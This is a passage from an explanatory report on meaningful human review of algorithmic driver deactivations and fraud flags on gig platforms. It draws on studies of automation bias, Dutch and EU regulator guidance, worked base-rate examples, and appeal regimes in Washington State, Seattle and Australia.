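The American researcher Ben Green, whose work the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites, made the best-known argument against relying on such reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. He argued that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look safe and let whoever chose the algorithm blame the reviewer. Green wanted agencies to show that their form of oversight works before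 they adopt an algorithm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts an experiment he had run earlier with Chen, in which participants read pretrial case files, some with a risk score. Participants anchored on the score, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap in their decisions.

A large European experiment found that professionals trusted software too little and were also influenced by it too much. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They first had 528 other people add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could keep or return borrowed money, then trained software on the results. Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs and earned more if the chosen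 applicant had done well. One group decided alone, a second got advice from software that took gender and nationality into account, and a third got advice from a "fair" version that ignored both. The researchers told participants which version they had.

The professionals followed the fair and discriminatory versions of the software equally often. Even when the software clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Without software they tended to favour women, but the discriminatory version led them to favour men. The fair version removed the gender gap but not the bias by nationality. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone does not prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

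Research on judges is similarly mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of that research, cites a laboratory study in which people changed only 7% of their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice. It also cites recent studies in which people often overrode recommendations. In one of the recent studies, some judges did better than the algorithm, but black convicts also received longer sentences, which suggests that some departures from the algorithm's advice reflect racial bias.

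Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave the software only information that the professionals also had, and nobody could question an applicant. Their experiment therefore resembles a review in which an employee looks at a score and a file for two minutes. It is weaker evidence about a reviewer who writes to Tomasz, learns about the tunnel and opens a map. Green's criticism applies most strongly to a review that adds no information.

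### People: who reviews and what they may consider

A platform can recruit people who know the work or people who know how software fails, whom *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls domain experts and oversight experts. A former driver would recognise that a hotel worker on late shifts can end up with the same driver three times in a week. A fraud analyst might know that the rule for flagging location jumps gives false alarms where GPS reception is poor. For a permanent deactivation, the platform may need both kinds of expert, an arrangement the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls a "team-in-the-loop".

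One way to test reviewers' competence is to ask them which change in the data would have stopped the software from flagging a particular driver. If none of them knows, they can only defer to the score or investigate the case from scratch.

The platform also has to decide how much discretion to give reviewers. In an example from the AP's draft, an algorithm at a delivery service uses customers' ratings to select complaints about couriers for investigation. A person then checks whether each complaint is specific and serious, because a customer may file a vague one just to harass the courier. A fixed list of factors makes reviewers more consistent, but it would not include a passenger's note about late shifts. The draft therefore recommends letting reviewers add factors and, where necessary, contact the person concerned.

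Discretion also allows reviewers to act on their own prejudices. Respondents in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), the summary of comments on the draft, warned of "selective automation bias", in which a reviewer follows the algorithm for one group of people and trusts their own judgement for another. A platform can check for this bias by comparing how often reviewers clear drivers of different backgrounds whose files contain similar evidence.

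### Technology and design: what the reviewer sees first

What a reviewer sees first tends to anchor the rest of the assessment, so a red score or the label "potential fraudster" can bias the reviewer before they have looked at any trips. The platform can hide the score until the reviewer has recorded a provisional view. This takes longer, so it suits deactivations for low ratings, which are rarely urgent. For urgent fraud flags, the screen can at least show the trips before the score.

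Hiding the score from reviewers achieves little if they see only flagged drivers, because they still know the software flagged each one. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests mixing in random people whom the algorithm did not select. But employees then open the files of drivers nobody suspects, so the platform should add only a few.

Explanations can also mislead reviewers. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Wrong recommendations made their choices less accurate when paired with limited but easily understood explanations. "Location jumped two kilometres" is such an explanation, because it is true and sounds conclusive. A map marking the last signal before the jump would help more, since the reviewer could see the tunnel entrance.

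Respondents to the AP's consultation pointed out that people also tend to overlook information that is not on the screen. The file could therefore state that nobody has contacted the driver yet. The reviewer should also be able to correct wrong data.

A platform can test whether the design works by checking whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same person, a question examined in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*. It could give several reviewers the same old file, showing half of them a score of 0.95 and the other half 0.60. If the first group upholds the flag much more often, the score is influencing their decisions more than the trips are.

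### Process: time and authority

The AP's draft sets no minimum time per case, because the right amount depends on the decision, but it recommends measuring, before the system goes live, how long reviewers need. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes a maximum workload per shift, rest periods after demanding decisions and no other tasks during reviews.

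A maximum number of cases per day gives reviewers time to consider each one, but it lets the queue grow, and suspended drivers lose income while they wait. A minimum shortens the queue but rewards the quickest answer, which is usually to accept the software's flag. Australia's Robodebt system, which reclaimed welfare payments between 2016 and 2019, had targets that prioritized the number of debt notices over their accuracy. According to the EDPS, many employees processed the notices without proper review. On a platform with the same problem, reviewers would probably clear a smaller share of drivers on the busiest nights.

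Reviewers also need to feel safe disagreeing with the software. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories. Advisers had permission to change its result but rarely did. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the advisers' handbook stated that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes.

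A platform can address this by asking for the same explanation whichever way the reviewer decides. It can't stop keeping records, because an inspector needs them. A tired employee will suspend Tomasz if that takes one click and clearing him takes a written paragraph. Reviewers also need to know how to enter a disagreement. In another of the AP's examples, a manager sees at once that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee, but has never learned how to change it in the system.

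A second reviewer can help if the two judge separately. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential check, in which the second person sees the first decision and can challenge it, from a parallel one, in which neither knows what the other decided. The sequential version makes it easier to correct the first person's reasoning, but the parallel version keeps that reasoning from influencing the second person and seems better for permanent deactivations. Uber's risk team in Kraków also needed two employees to agree. The EDPS checklist includes a procedure for ties. A natural rule would be to let the driver keep working unless two of the platform's employees agree on deactivation.

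### Governance: who can change the rule

After a reviewer clears 30 drivers who were flagged because of the same tunnel, the software will still flag the next one, so the platform must decide who can change the rule. Leaving this to the engineers keeps the software consistent, but they may hear about the problem late. The EDPS checklist gives reviewers "stop-the-line" authority, which lets them halt the system without fear of reprisals if they suspect a general fault. Halting all fraud detection would be risky, so a platform could let reviewers switch off a single rule for a day while an engineer examines it. If reviewers are still clearing the same false alarm weeks later, the platform isn't using their decisions to fix the software.

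The AP's draft says the organisation must remain responsible for the outcome. Green and the researcher Ben Wagner warned at a 2024 event that reviewers can take the blame for harm caused by a bad design or by the choice to use an algorithm at all. Respondents to the consultation made a similar point and wanted training for managers as well as reviewers. The Platform Work Directive protects oversight staff from dismissal for doing their job, but it doesn't stop a company from blaming them for its own mistakes.

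Governance also includes being able to prove that the review took place. In August 2025, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) asked the Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, for a plan to ensure that people selected as risks would face significant consequences only after meaningful human intervention. According to the Belastingdienst, the regulator was concerned that this intervention was sometimes missing or that the tax authority could not yet demonstrate it.

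### An invented caseload of 3,456 flags

Suppose a platform runs fraud software on its 120,000 drivers for one month, and 1% of them commit fraud. The software flags 90% of the fraudulent drivers and 2% of the honest ones.

- Fraudsters: 1% × 120,000 = 1,200, of whom the software flags 90%, or 1,080.
- Honest drivers: 118,800, of whom the software flags 2%, or 2,376.
- Total flags: 1,080 + 2,376 = 3,456.
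- Innocent share of flagged drivers: 2,376 ÷ 3,456 = about 69%.

More than two in three of the drivers the software flags are innocent, even though it has a low error rate and catches most fraudsters. Honest drivers outnumber fraudsters by 99 to one, so the small share of them it wrongly flags still outnumbers the fraudsters it catches.

At 20 minutes per case, the reviews take 1,152 hours, which is a month's work for about seven full-time employees. At two minutes they take 115 hours, which one person could do in a month. If an hour of review costs €30, the shorter reviews save the platform about €31,000. But if two minutes is only long enough to approve the flag, all 2,376 innocent drivers lose their accounts. At Tomasz's usual earnings, they would lose a total of €270,000 for each working day they are suspended.

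Reviewers would also have 1,188 fewer cases and 396 fewer hours of work if the software wrongly flagged only 1% of honest drivers. The EDPS checklist treats frequent human intervention as a sign of a defective system, and advises against using a system that needs it to avoid harm. By that standard, this software is unfit to suspend anyone. It is still useful for choosing whom to investigate, because nearly one in three flagged drivers has committed fraud, compared with one in a hundred drivers overall.

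### How to read an overturn rate

The overturn rate is the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers reverse. At the invented platform, perfect reviewers would reject 69% of flags. If the actual reviewers rejected only 2%, they would clear just 69 drivers, and at least 2,307 innocent ones would remain suspended. A rate that low would be strong evidence of rubber-stamping.

The same 2% would be about right if the software were far more accurate. Suppose it wrongly flagged only one honest driver in 5,000:

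| | Original software | More accurate software |
|---|---|---|
| Honest drivers wrongly flagged | 2% | 0.02% |
| Correct flags | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Wrong flags | 2,376 | 24 |
| Correct overturn rate | 69% | 2% |
| Review at 20 minutes a case | 1,152 hours | 368 hours |

An outsider who sees only a low overturn rate cannot tell these situations apart. The same problem arises with VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The EDPS cites an audit that found police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases.

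A high overturn rate doesn't prove that reviewers are doing good work either. If the reviewers at the invented platform ignored the files and cleared 69% of flagged drivers at random, their overturn rate would be exactly right, but they would suspend about 740 innocent drivers and clear about 740 fraudsters. In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, the professionals often went against the software, but its discrimination still affected their choices.

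The platform has to check a sample of the reviewers' decisions. It could draw 100 suspended drivers and 100 cleared drivers at random and give their files to investigators who see neither the software's score nor the reviewer's decision. The investigators should have more time than the reviewers had, and should contact the drivers. If they find that 20 of the 100 suspended drivers were innocent, about 20% of suspensions were wrong, give or take eight percentage points. Some cases will remain unclear, and the platform should report those separately instead of counting them as correct.

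In its checklist, the EDPS gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate and asks for a mix of outcomes. At the invented platform, that would be about 346 cases, and at an hour each, the check would add 30% to the hours spent on review. The EDPS also points out that sampling happens after the decisions are made and can miss errors in cases outside the sample. So if several of the wrong suspensions come from one rule, the platform should reopen every case under that rule.

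Planted cases make it possible to test reviewers even when the truth about real cases is unknown. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls this mystery shopping. The organisation slips in misleading data or a wrong output and checks whether the reviewer objects. A platform could use altered copies of old files, so that no real driver loses an account. Airport security does something similar by projecting fictional threats onto X-ray images and telling screeners immediately whether they spotted them.

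Such tests are most useful when the software is accurate, because people become less vigilant when errors are rare. With the more accurate version, a reviewer would see an innocent driver's case only once in 46 cases on average. But the AP warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm, so the platform should use the results to improve training and staffing before it uses them against an individual reviewer.

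### What to leave to the software

Reviewers can make decisions worse if they have no more information than the software and tend to add their own biases. The AP's draft accepts that human bias may be an argument for using an algorithm, and that software is better suited to assessing some factors, such as a required number of years of experience. On a platform, matching by distance and waiting time is a good candidate for software. A dispatcher who overrode the software would mostly be slower and might favour drivers they liked.

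Under the Platform Work Directive, software cannot suspend a driver on its own, however accurate it becomes. It may still clear a flagged driver, because the restriction applies to decisions against workers. If a map check automatically cleared 1,000 of the 2,376 innocent drivers, the same team could spend 28 minutes on each remaining case instead of 20. Fraudsters might learn to fake their location jumps near tunnels, so the platform should have people check some of the automatic clearances.

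Software can also help reviewers concentrate on the parts of a case where they add most. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) tested this on papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. A score from the best of three AI models ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Human judgements of ten aspects of the papers did so about 87% of the time. Combining the AI score with two or three well-chosen human judgements worked at least as well as using all ten.

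A suspected fraud case differs from a conference paper, and the reviewer still has to consider all the relevant evidence. But the result suggests how the reviewer should spend the 20 minutes. In Tomasz's case, the software can count the trips and measure the jump, while the reviewer finds out whether the passenger works at the hotel and whether the route runs through a tunnel.

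## Appeals decided by the platform and appeals decided by outsiders

A well-trained reviewer with enough time and authority can clear Tomasz, but that reviewer still works for the company that suspended him. In Washington State, ride-hailing drivers can take some deactivations to a union-run centre, which negotiates for them and can bring a case before a panel with a neutral member. Delivery workers in Seattle have had a separate law since January 2025. Platform workers in Australia have been able to go to a national tribunal since February 2025.

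### Appeals inside the company

One of the most detailed public accounts of an internal review at Uber comes from Australia. In Fair Work Commission's *Shahid Mansoor v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), the country's workplace tribunal set out what Uber did after a passenger accused a driver of sexual misconduct during a trip, which he denied:

- 29 May 2025: An employee spoke to the passenger, told the driver about the complaint in the app and restricted his account.
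- 30 May: An employee spoke to the driver.
- 7 June: Uber sent him a preliminary notice. He had seven days to answer in writing and two days to ask for a discussion. He could bring a supporter, but not a lawyer acting professionally.
- 9–11 June: He answered in writing and had the discussion.
- 13 June: Uber closed his account and wrote, "This decision is final."

People handled the case throughout and spoke to the driver twice. In the Amsterdam appeal, one undisputed interview had been enough to make it plausible that a human had intervened. But Uber's preliminary notice listed two complaints from 2018 and left out the accusation of 29 May. The driver replied that nobody had told him what had happened, and guessed that a passenger had misread him adjusting his seat belt. He didn't see the details of the complaint until Uber filed its evidence with the tribunal.

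Elsewhere the internal route can be less formal. Yoon-Hendricks (2023) reports in *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* that drivers in Seattle could ring a call centre or visit a local office. Researchers at the University of Washington found these channels often unhelpful, particularly for immigrants who did not speak or read English as a first language. One driver, Anwar Abdella, lost his Uber account in September 2022 after what he said was an attack by two drunk passengers. The police found him not at fault, but he said Uber did not respond until March, when a resolution centre was helping him. Uber restored the account that summer.

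Chat support has similar limits in India. Kumar and Narayanan (2026), in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, interviewed 16 platform workers and 21 other people involved in the industry. Workers used chat more than any other support feature, but it worked poorly for penalties, deactivations and missing payments. They thought having only a chatbot was unfair and wanted a deadline after which a person would take over. Sixteen worker interviews are too few to show how common these problems are.

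Figures on how often platforms reverse their own decisions are hard to find. In the statements that Yoon-Hendricks quotes, Uber describes "a rigorous evaluation process, controlled by humans" and Lyft refers to its review processes, but neither gives the share of appeals that succeed. There appears to be no European figure either; even the Garante's inspections of Foodinho did not produce one.

### Washington State's appeals for ride-hailing drivers

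Seattle opened a resolution centre for Uber and Lyft drivers in July 2021, run by the Drivers Union, a Teamsters affiliate. A Washington state law replaced the city scheme for deactivations from January 2023. The law bars ride-hailing companies from funding or controlling the administration of the centre that represents drivers. The state gave the Drivers Union the contract to run the centre.

Uber was the first company to sign an appeals agreement with the centre. Washington's labour department, L&I, announced the agreement in September 2023 in *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement*. GeekWire's *Uber inks first-in-the-nation deal with Washington state for driver appeal process* reports that it affects about 35,000 Uber drivers.

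An appeal has four stages:

1. The company notifies the driver at the time of the deactivation. It has to give the reason, the internal policy the driver broke, the start date, and either an end date with the steps needed to return or confirmation that the block is permanent. It must also give the centre's contact details.
2. A union representative interviews the driver for up to an hour, often in the driver's own language, and collects messages, earnings records and other evidence.
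3. The union's lawyers ask the company why it deactivated the driver and try to negotiate a settlement.
4. If they fail, a panel that includes a neutral member, whom both sides have agreed on, decides whether the company had just cause. Its decision is binding and can include back pay.

Union staff told Nagaraj Rao and colleagues that most cases settle before the last stage. The staff had wanted something like a "night court" that could handle many cases quickly. But according to University of Washington figures, drivers who got their accounts back under the city scheme had been suspended for a median of 111 days.

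The state system also has large exclusions. According to Washington L&I's *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*, a driver can appeal a block only if it lasts at least three consecutive days and does not relate to an allegation of discrimination, harassment, assault or wilful fraud. The company and the centre may agree on further exclusions. Tomasz's four-day suspension would be long enough, but the platform accused him of collusion and faking his location. If it called that wilful fraud, he would probably have only the internal appeal.

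The exclusion depends on an allegation made by the company. A driver whose licence has expired therefore gets a representative and possibly a neutral panel, while a driver wrongly accused of fraud, who may need them more, gets neither. Washington could reduce this problem without allowing a full appeal in every fraud case, for instance by letting the neutral member check whether the company has any evidence for the allegation.

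### Working out the lost pay

A driver who wins can claim the pay he lost. The basic method is to take his average daily earnings over the 12 weeks (84 days) before the deactivation and multiply by the number of days he was blocked. A driver who earned $9,240 in those weeks averaged $110 a day, so for the median suspension of 111 days he could claim $12,210, plus interest at 12%.

If the company does not supply his earnings or rejects his evidence of them, the claim uses a fixed rate of $200 a day, or $22,200 in this example. The company therefore has a good reason to hand over the data when a driver's average earnings are below that rate.

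Until recently the union collected the figures from screenshots, which was slow, and some drivers could not take any because the company had locked them out of the app. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues built FareShare, a tool that imports a driver's trips and earnings from an Uber or Lyft account and produces a report for arbitration. It cut the time needed to gather the earnings from about 25 minutes to 2.5 minutes per case, and the time needed to prepare the report from two or three hours to two minutes.

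The researchers tested FareShare at the union from 31 December 2024 to 31 March 2025, and 122 users connected 178 accounts. No data arrived from 35 of the accounts (20%), most of them Uber accounts. Uber's security system also warned some drivers about a login from the wrong city, such as Chicago, which made them fear losing their accounts. The lawyers therefore kept collecting screenshots. In one case, Lyft or Uber had left a disputed trip out of its records, and the lawyers used the trip's coordinates from the FareShare data to show where it had taken place, a use the researchers had not planned.

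The tool calculates what a deactivation cost, which helps in negotiation. To judge whether the company was right to deactivate the driver, the lawyers still need to know the company's reasons.

By late 2024 the union had helped more than 1,400 drivers back onto the apps and recovered about $3.5 million. That is roughly $2,500 per reactivated driver, or less than 13 days' pay at the fixed rate, far below the pay for 111 days of lost work. Some of the gap may come from settlements in which drivers gave up part of their claim to return sooner. Some probably also comes from drivers who were owed nothing because their documents really had expired.

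### Seattle's law for delivery workers

Seattle's 2023 ordinance on app-based workers covers delivery and similar work but not ride-hailing. It requires a platform's deactivation policy to be reasonably related to "safe and efficient operations" and lists eight kinds of policy that fail this test, including deactivation based solely on a figure calculated from customers' ratings. Uber's deactivations in Europe for persistently low ratings would have been hard to defend under a rule like this, even if a person had approved every one.

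GeekWire's *Uber sues Seattle over new law regulating how delivery platforms boot drivers* lists human review of all deactivations among the law's requirements. A worker normally gets 14 days' notice and the records behind the decision. The exception is "egregious misconduct", which includes endangering or harassing someone or intentionally causing economic harm. In those cases the platform may block the worker at once but must finish its investigation within 14 days, except in extraordinary circumstances. A courier accused of faking deliveries would presumably fall under the exception but could still challenge the decision, unlike a ride-hailing driver in the state system.

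An app-based worker in Seattle who wants to challenge a deactivation first appeals to the company. Uber's *Seattle Deactivations* (2025) describes this internal procedure for workers, and the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance* gives them 90 days to use it. The worker can sue once the company has replied, or after 14 days without a reply.

Until the end of May 2027, Seattle's labour office can check whether a platform gave notice, shared its records and answered a challenge on time, but not whether it had a permissible reason for a particular deactivation. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *What Deactivation Rights can the Office of Labor Standards enforce?* also gives June 2027 as the start date for enforcing the duty to investigate fairly. Before then, a platform that sends every document on time but upholds the deactivation without properly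 reviewing it faces little risk of action by the city, though the worker can take it to court.

The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge by Uber* (2026) reports that 249 workers asked the office about the law from January 2025 to early March 2026. Staff helped over 30 of them return to work and made companies repeat the process in more than 20 cases. These figures don't give a success rate, because many of the workers may only have wanted information.

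Uber and the grocery platform Instacart are trying to overturn parts of the ordinance. They argue that requiring them to write down a policy, with limits on its content, forces them to speak and so violates their constitutional right to free speech. On 4 March 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to block the ordinance in *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle*. The majority held that the ordinance regulates what companies do to workers' accounts, and that any effect on speech is incidental. One of the three judges disagreed on that point and wanted the lower court to reconsider it.

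The ruling concerns a preliminary injunction, so it does not finally settle whether the ordinance is constitutional. Morse (2026) reported in *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling* that in June the city was opposing the companies' request to reconsider it. It is unclear how the court responded. The judges also mention an agreed stay during the appeals without explaining what it covers. The city's figures suggest that the stay did not stop enforcement altogether.

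### Australia's unfair-deactivation claims

Australian platform workers can ask the Fair Work Commission to reverse a deactivation that took effect on or after 26 February 2025. They must apply within 21 days, have worked regularly through the platform for at least six months, and earn less than a ceiling that HR Legal (2025) puts at A$183,100. They must also meet two of three conditions: weak bargaining power, pay no higher than an employee's for comparable work, and little control over how they work.

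The Commission considers whether the platform had a valid reason connected with the worker's conduct or capacity, and whether it followed a code of procedure. Under the code, the platform has to warn the worker, send a preliminary notice with its reasons and let the worker answer. It can skip the warning if it has reasonable grounds to suspend the worker immediately. According to Marsdens' *Protections for employee-like workers*, a human representative of the platform must consider the answer and make any further inquiries that are reasonably necessary before the platform may send a final notice. The code's original text, the Federal Register of Legislation's *Fair Work (Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code) Instrument 2024* (2024), also includes rules on record keeping and on a worker's access to data after reinstatement.

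This is more specific than the EU directive, which doesn't require the platform to hear the worker before it decides. The Federal Register of Legislation lists the original version as superseded since June 2026, but the rulings below concern earlier deactivations.

The Commission accepted that Uber could suspend the driver accused of sexual misconduct without first giving him a warning, because the accusation concerned passengers' safety. But it found that the deactivation breached the code, because neither the preliminary nor the final notice described what he was accused of doing on 29 May. A defective notice does not prove that an accusation is false, and the Commission also had to consider whether serious misconduct had taken place. On 17 October, 126 days after the final notice, it ordered Uber to reactivate him and pay lost earnings.

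The parties disagreed about how to calculate those earnings, a kind of dispute familiar to the Washington union. Uber averaged the previous 12 months and got A$685 a week, while the driver counted only the period since he had begun driving full-time and got A$951. Over 18 weeks, the difference is nearly A$4,800.

FairWorkMate's *Application by the Applicant* and its companion summaries of other rulings describe two other platform workers who won in similar circumstances. Uber Eats closed a courier's account after two complaints and told the Fair Work Commission that it had complied with the code. The Commission disagreed and ordered his reactivation (FairWorkMate's entry for early 2026). The ride-hailing company DiDi removed the other worker, a 66-year-old driver, after a passenger accused him of racist behaviour.

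Platforms that follow the code's steps can win before the Commission. HR Legal describes a case in which the Commission upheld Uber's deactivation of a courier whose satisfaction rating had fallen below the company's minimum of 85%. Uber had sent every notice and warning that the code requires. In Seattle, a policy of removing couriers solely for such a rating would be unlawful. FairWorkMate reports that the Commission also dismissed the claim of an Uber driver whom two passengers had accused of asking for payment outside the app.

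Uber has sometimes reversed a deactivation before a ruling. In the Fair Work Commission's *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), a passenger said a driver had threatened him with a baseball bat. The driver denied having a weapon and said the passengers had assaulted him after he asked them to stop using drugs in his car. He had called the emergency number immediately and reported the incident to the police. Uber deactivated the driver's account on 8 April 2025 and restored it on 19 May, just before it responded to his claim. It accepted that it could not show the deactivation had been fair, but argued that the case was over because he was driving again.

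The Fair Work Commission ordered reactivation even though the driver's account was already open, and told the two sides to work out his lost pay. The order still mattered because the Commission can award lost pay only alongside such an order. If Uber had been right, a platform could have avoided paying for months of lost work by restoring a driver just before the hearing. The issue returned when Uber Eats declined to defend another deactivation and reactivated the courier seven weeks after he applied, which left the Commission to deal with his claim for lost pay.

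These seven cases are too few, and too selectively reported, to calculate a success rate from. The Commission's file numbers give a rough idea of demand. A claim lodged on 9 April 2025 was number 38 for the year, and one lodged on 30 June was number 141. If the numbers are consecutive, about 140 workers applied in the first four months.

It is also unclear how far the system covers temporary blocks. The law counts a suspension as a deactivation if the worker can no longer work through the platform. In a recent case, Uber denied that it had deactivated the driver, and according to FairWorkMate, the Commission put the case on hold until a larger bench had ruled.

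| | Washington: ride-hailing | Seattle: delivery | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Just cause | Policy related to safe and efficient operations, with some grounds banned | Valid reason and correct procedure |
| Notice | Written reasons at the time of the block | Usually 14 days | Warning, preliminary notice and final notice, with exceptions |
| People involved | Union representative, then a panel with a neutral member | Company reviewer, then a court; city officials check procedure | Company representative, then the Commission |
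| Remedy | Reactivation, back pay | New process or reactivation; private lawsuit | Reactivation, lost pay |
| Who is left out | Drivers accused of assault, harassment, discrimination or wilful fraud; blocks under three days | Ride-hailing drivers | Workers with less than six months' regular work or high earnings |
| Status | In force | In force, under challenge in court | In force, with a revised code |
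| Cases | Over 1,400 reactivated by late 2024, including the city scheme | Over 30 reactivated by March 2026 | About 140 claims by June 2025, estimated from file numbers |

### Why 80% is not the error rate

The 80% reversal rate from Washington covers only drivers who qualified for representation by the union, not everyone who lost an account or complained to Uber and Lyft. Very different error rates could produce the same 80%. Suppose companies deactivate 1,000 drivers, 100 of them find a representative, and the appeals always reach the right result:

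| | Few mistakes | Many mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers deactivated | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly deactivated | 100 | 500 |
| Wrongly deactivated and represented | 80 | 80 |
| Rightly deactivated and represented | 20 | 20 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 80% | 80% |
| Share of all deactivations that were wrong | 10% | 50% |
| Wrongly deactivated, with no representative | 20 | 420 |

The union would see the same 100 people in both cases. To produce the 80% figure, wrongly deactivated drivers would have to be 36 times as likely as the others to get a representative if the platform made few mistakes, but only four times as likely if it made many. A ratio of 36 would be implausible if drivers decided for themselves whether to complain, but it is more plausible when the rules exclude anyone accused of assault or fraud.

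A driver can also be reactivated without the original decision being overturned. *Deactivation with and without Representation*, the University of Washington study behind the figure, drew on about 1,400 cases from the resolution centre, a survey of 134 drivers and focus groups with 16. Over half of the deactivations were for minor matters such as an expired licence or a scanned copy instead of an original document. If 55 of 100 deactivated drivers have such a problem and 50 of them fix it, while 30 of the other 45 clear their names, 80 return to work, but the company may have been right to block the 50 until they sent the correct papers.

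The researchers found that drivers of colour lost their accounts about as often as white drivers but got them back more often through the centre. They concluded that companies deactivate drivers of colour more often for problems that can be resolved. Lyft objected that the study covered only the centre and not other ways of requesting a review.

Lyft has a point, though it doesn't entirely help the company. Suppose that 100 white drivers and 100 drivers of colour lose their accounts, and 60 in each group have an easily resolved problem. If ordinary customer support resolves 40 of the easy cases from white drivers but only 10 of those from drivers of colour, the centre receives 20 easy and 40 hard cases from white drivers, and 50 easy and 40 hard cases from drivers of colour. Drivers of colour will then do better at the centre even if the companies deactivated both groups for the same reasons.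 The unequal treatment would be in the internal appeal, perhaps because of language.

Comparing drivers with and without a representative raises the same difficulty, because a driver who contacts a union may be better organised or have a stronger case. If the centre had more eligible cases than its staff could handle, it could choose by lottery whom to represent first, and the comparison would then show the effect of representation.

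Human Rights Watch's Texas survey covered platform workers rather than appellants, so it avoids the centre's selection problem. Nearly half of the deactivated workers in the survey were later cleared, which is a better guide to mistakes than the 80% figure. But the survey relies on workers' own reports and has other biases. Workers whom a platform wrongly removed for good may have left the industry and never seen the survey, while workers with a grievance may have been keener to answer it. The survey also counts people rather than deactivations, so a worker whom platforms blocked three times and cleared once appears as cleared.

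*Driven Out By AI*, by the American campaign group Action Center on Race and the Economy, surveyed only drivers who had lost an account in the previous five years, 727 in all. Their answers can describe what an appeal is like, but not how common deactivation is.

Nearly a third of the Texas workers had lost access to an account at least once, while Uber says in Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers* that fewer than 2% of its New York City drivers were permanently deactivated in half a year. The figures are easier to reconcile given that the Texas survey also counted temporary blocks on any platform, and that Uber's figure covers only six months. At 2% every six months, about 18% of drivers who stayed for five years would permanently lose their accounts.

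### Safety, privacy and cost

Platforms' strongest objection to outside appeals concerns passengers who report violence or sexual misconduct. An Uber manager told the Australian Commission that passengers must be able to make such reports without appearing in a legal proceeding, or fewer would come forward. In the case before the Commission, Uber relied on the passenger's complaint and its own notes of a call with her, and checked whether she had a pattern of false reports.

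That check can't detect a passenger's first false complaint. Many of the 16 drivers in the Seattle focus groups said they had lost their accounts because of complaints that were invented, retaliatory or racist, and Abdella suggested that some passengers complain to get a refund. The drivers' versions of events are no easier to verify than the passengers', so someone still has to compare them with any other evidence, such as the route, messages, a police report or a dashcam recording.

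Washington protects passengers by excluding these allegations from its appeals, so an innocent driver can appeal only to the company's own reviewer. Australia lets the driver bring a claim and can hear it without the passenger in the room. An arbitrator could also put the driver's questions to the passenger in writing. That seems a better compromise than excluding the case, especially since the platform can keep the driver suspended in the meantime.

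Uber also objects that Seattle's ordinance would force it to disclose confidential information. Platforms can remove a passenger's name and address from the file, but a driver who learns the date and the alleged act will often know who complained. That risk is serious after an accusation of assault, but it can't justify withholding the records in every case, because it hardly arises when the dispute is about a licence, a rating or a jump in GPS data.

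Lyft argues that it has no interest in unnecessary deactivations because they hurt its business. They do if Lyft removes so many drivers that passengers wait longer. But a single wrongful deactivation costs Lyft very little because another driver takes the rides, while the blocked driver in the earlier example loses $110 a day.

Back pay moves part of that loss to the platform. Two more hours of an employee's time at $30 an hour would cost $60, about half of what the driver loses in a day. If the platform expects to pay for every day of a wrongful block, it has a financial reason to spend those two hours at the start. Without back pay, a delay of 111 days costs the platform almost nothing.

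## How Fairwork rates appeals and human contact

Outside places such as Washington State and Australia, a deactivated worker usually depends on the appeal the platform offers. Fairwork, a research project of the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, compares these appeals across companies. It gives each platform a score out of ten, based on five principles: fair pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. By July 2025 it had rated platforms in 38 countries, according to its German ratings (Fairwork, 2025).

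### How a platform earns a point

Each principle is worth two points, and a platform can earn the second only if it has the first. Under the fair management principle, the first point is for due process, which covers human contact and appeals, and the second is for equal treatment.

Fairwork's researchers begin with contracts, published policies and the app itself. They then invite the platform to submit evidence and interview workers, who can show them their contracts and the app's support screens. They interviewed 48 workers for the German ratings of 2025, 56 for the Spanish ratings and 55 for the Polish. If a company won't take part, they use only the documents and interviews.

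The national team proposes a score. Reviewers from Fairwork's central team and from other countries then score the same evidence independently, and everyone meets to agree on a result. The platform can send more evidence before the score becomes final.

Fairwork gives a platform a point only if the evidence shows that it meets the conditions. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach when it expected Uber to support its account of its reviews with evidence. But Fairwork, unlike the Garante in the Foodinho case, can't order a company to hand over records, so the company decides which internal documents the researchers see.

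### What counts as due process

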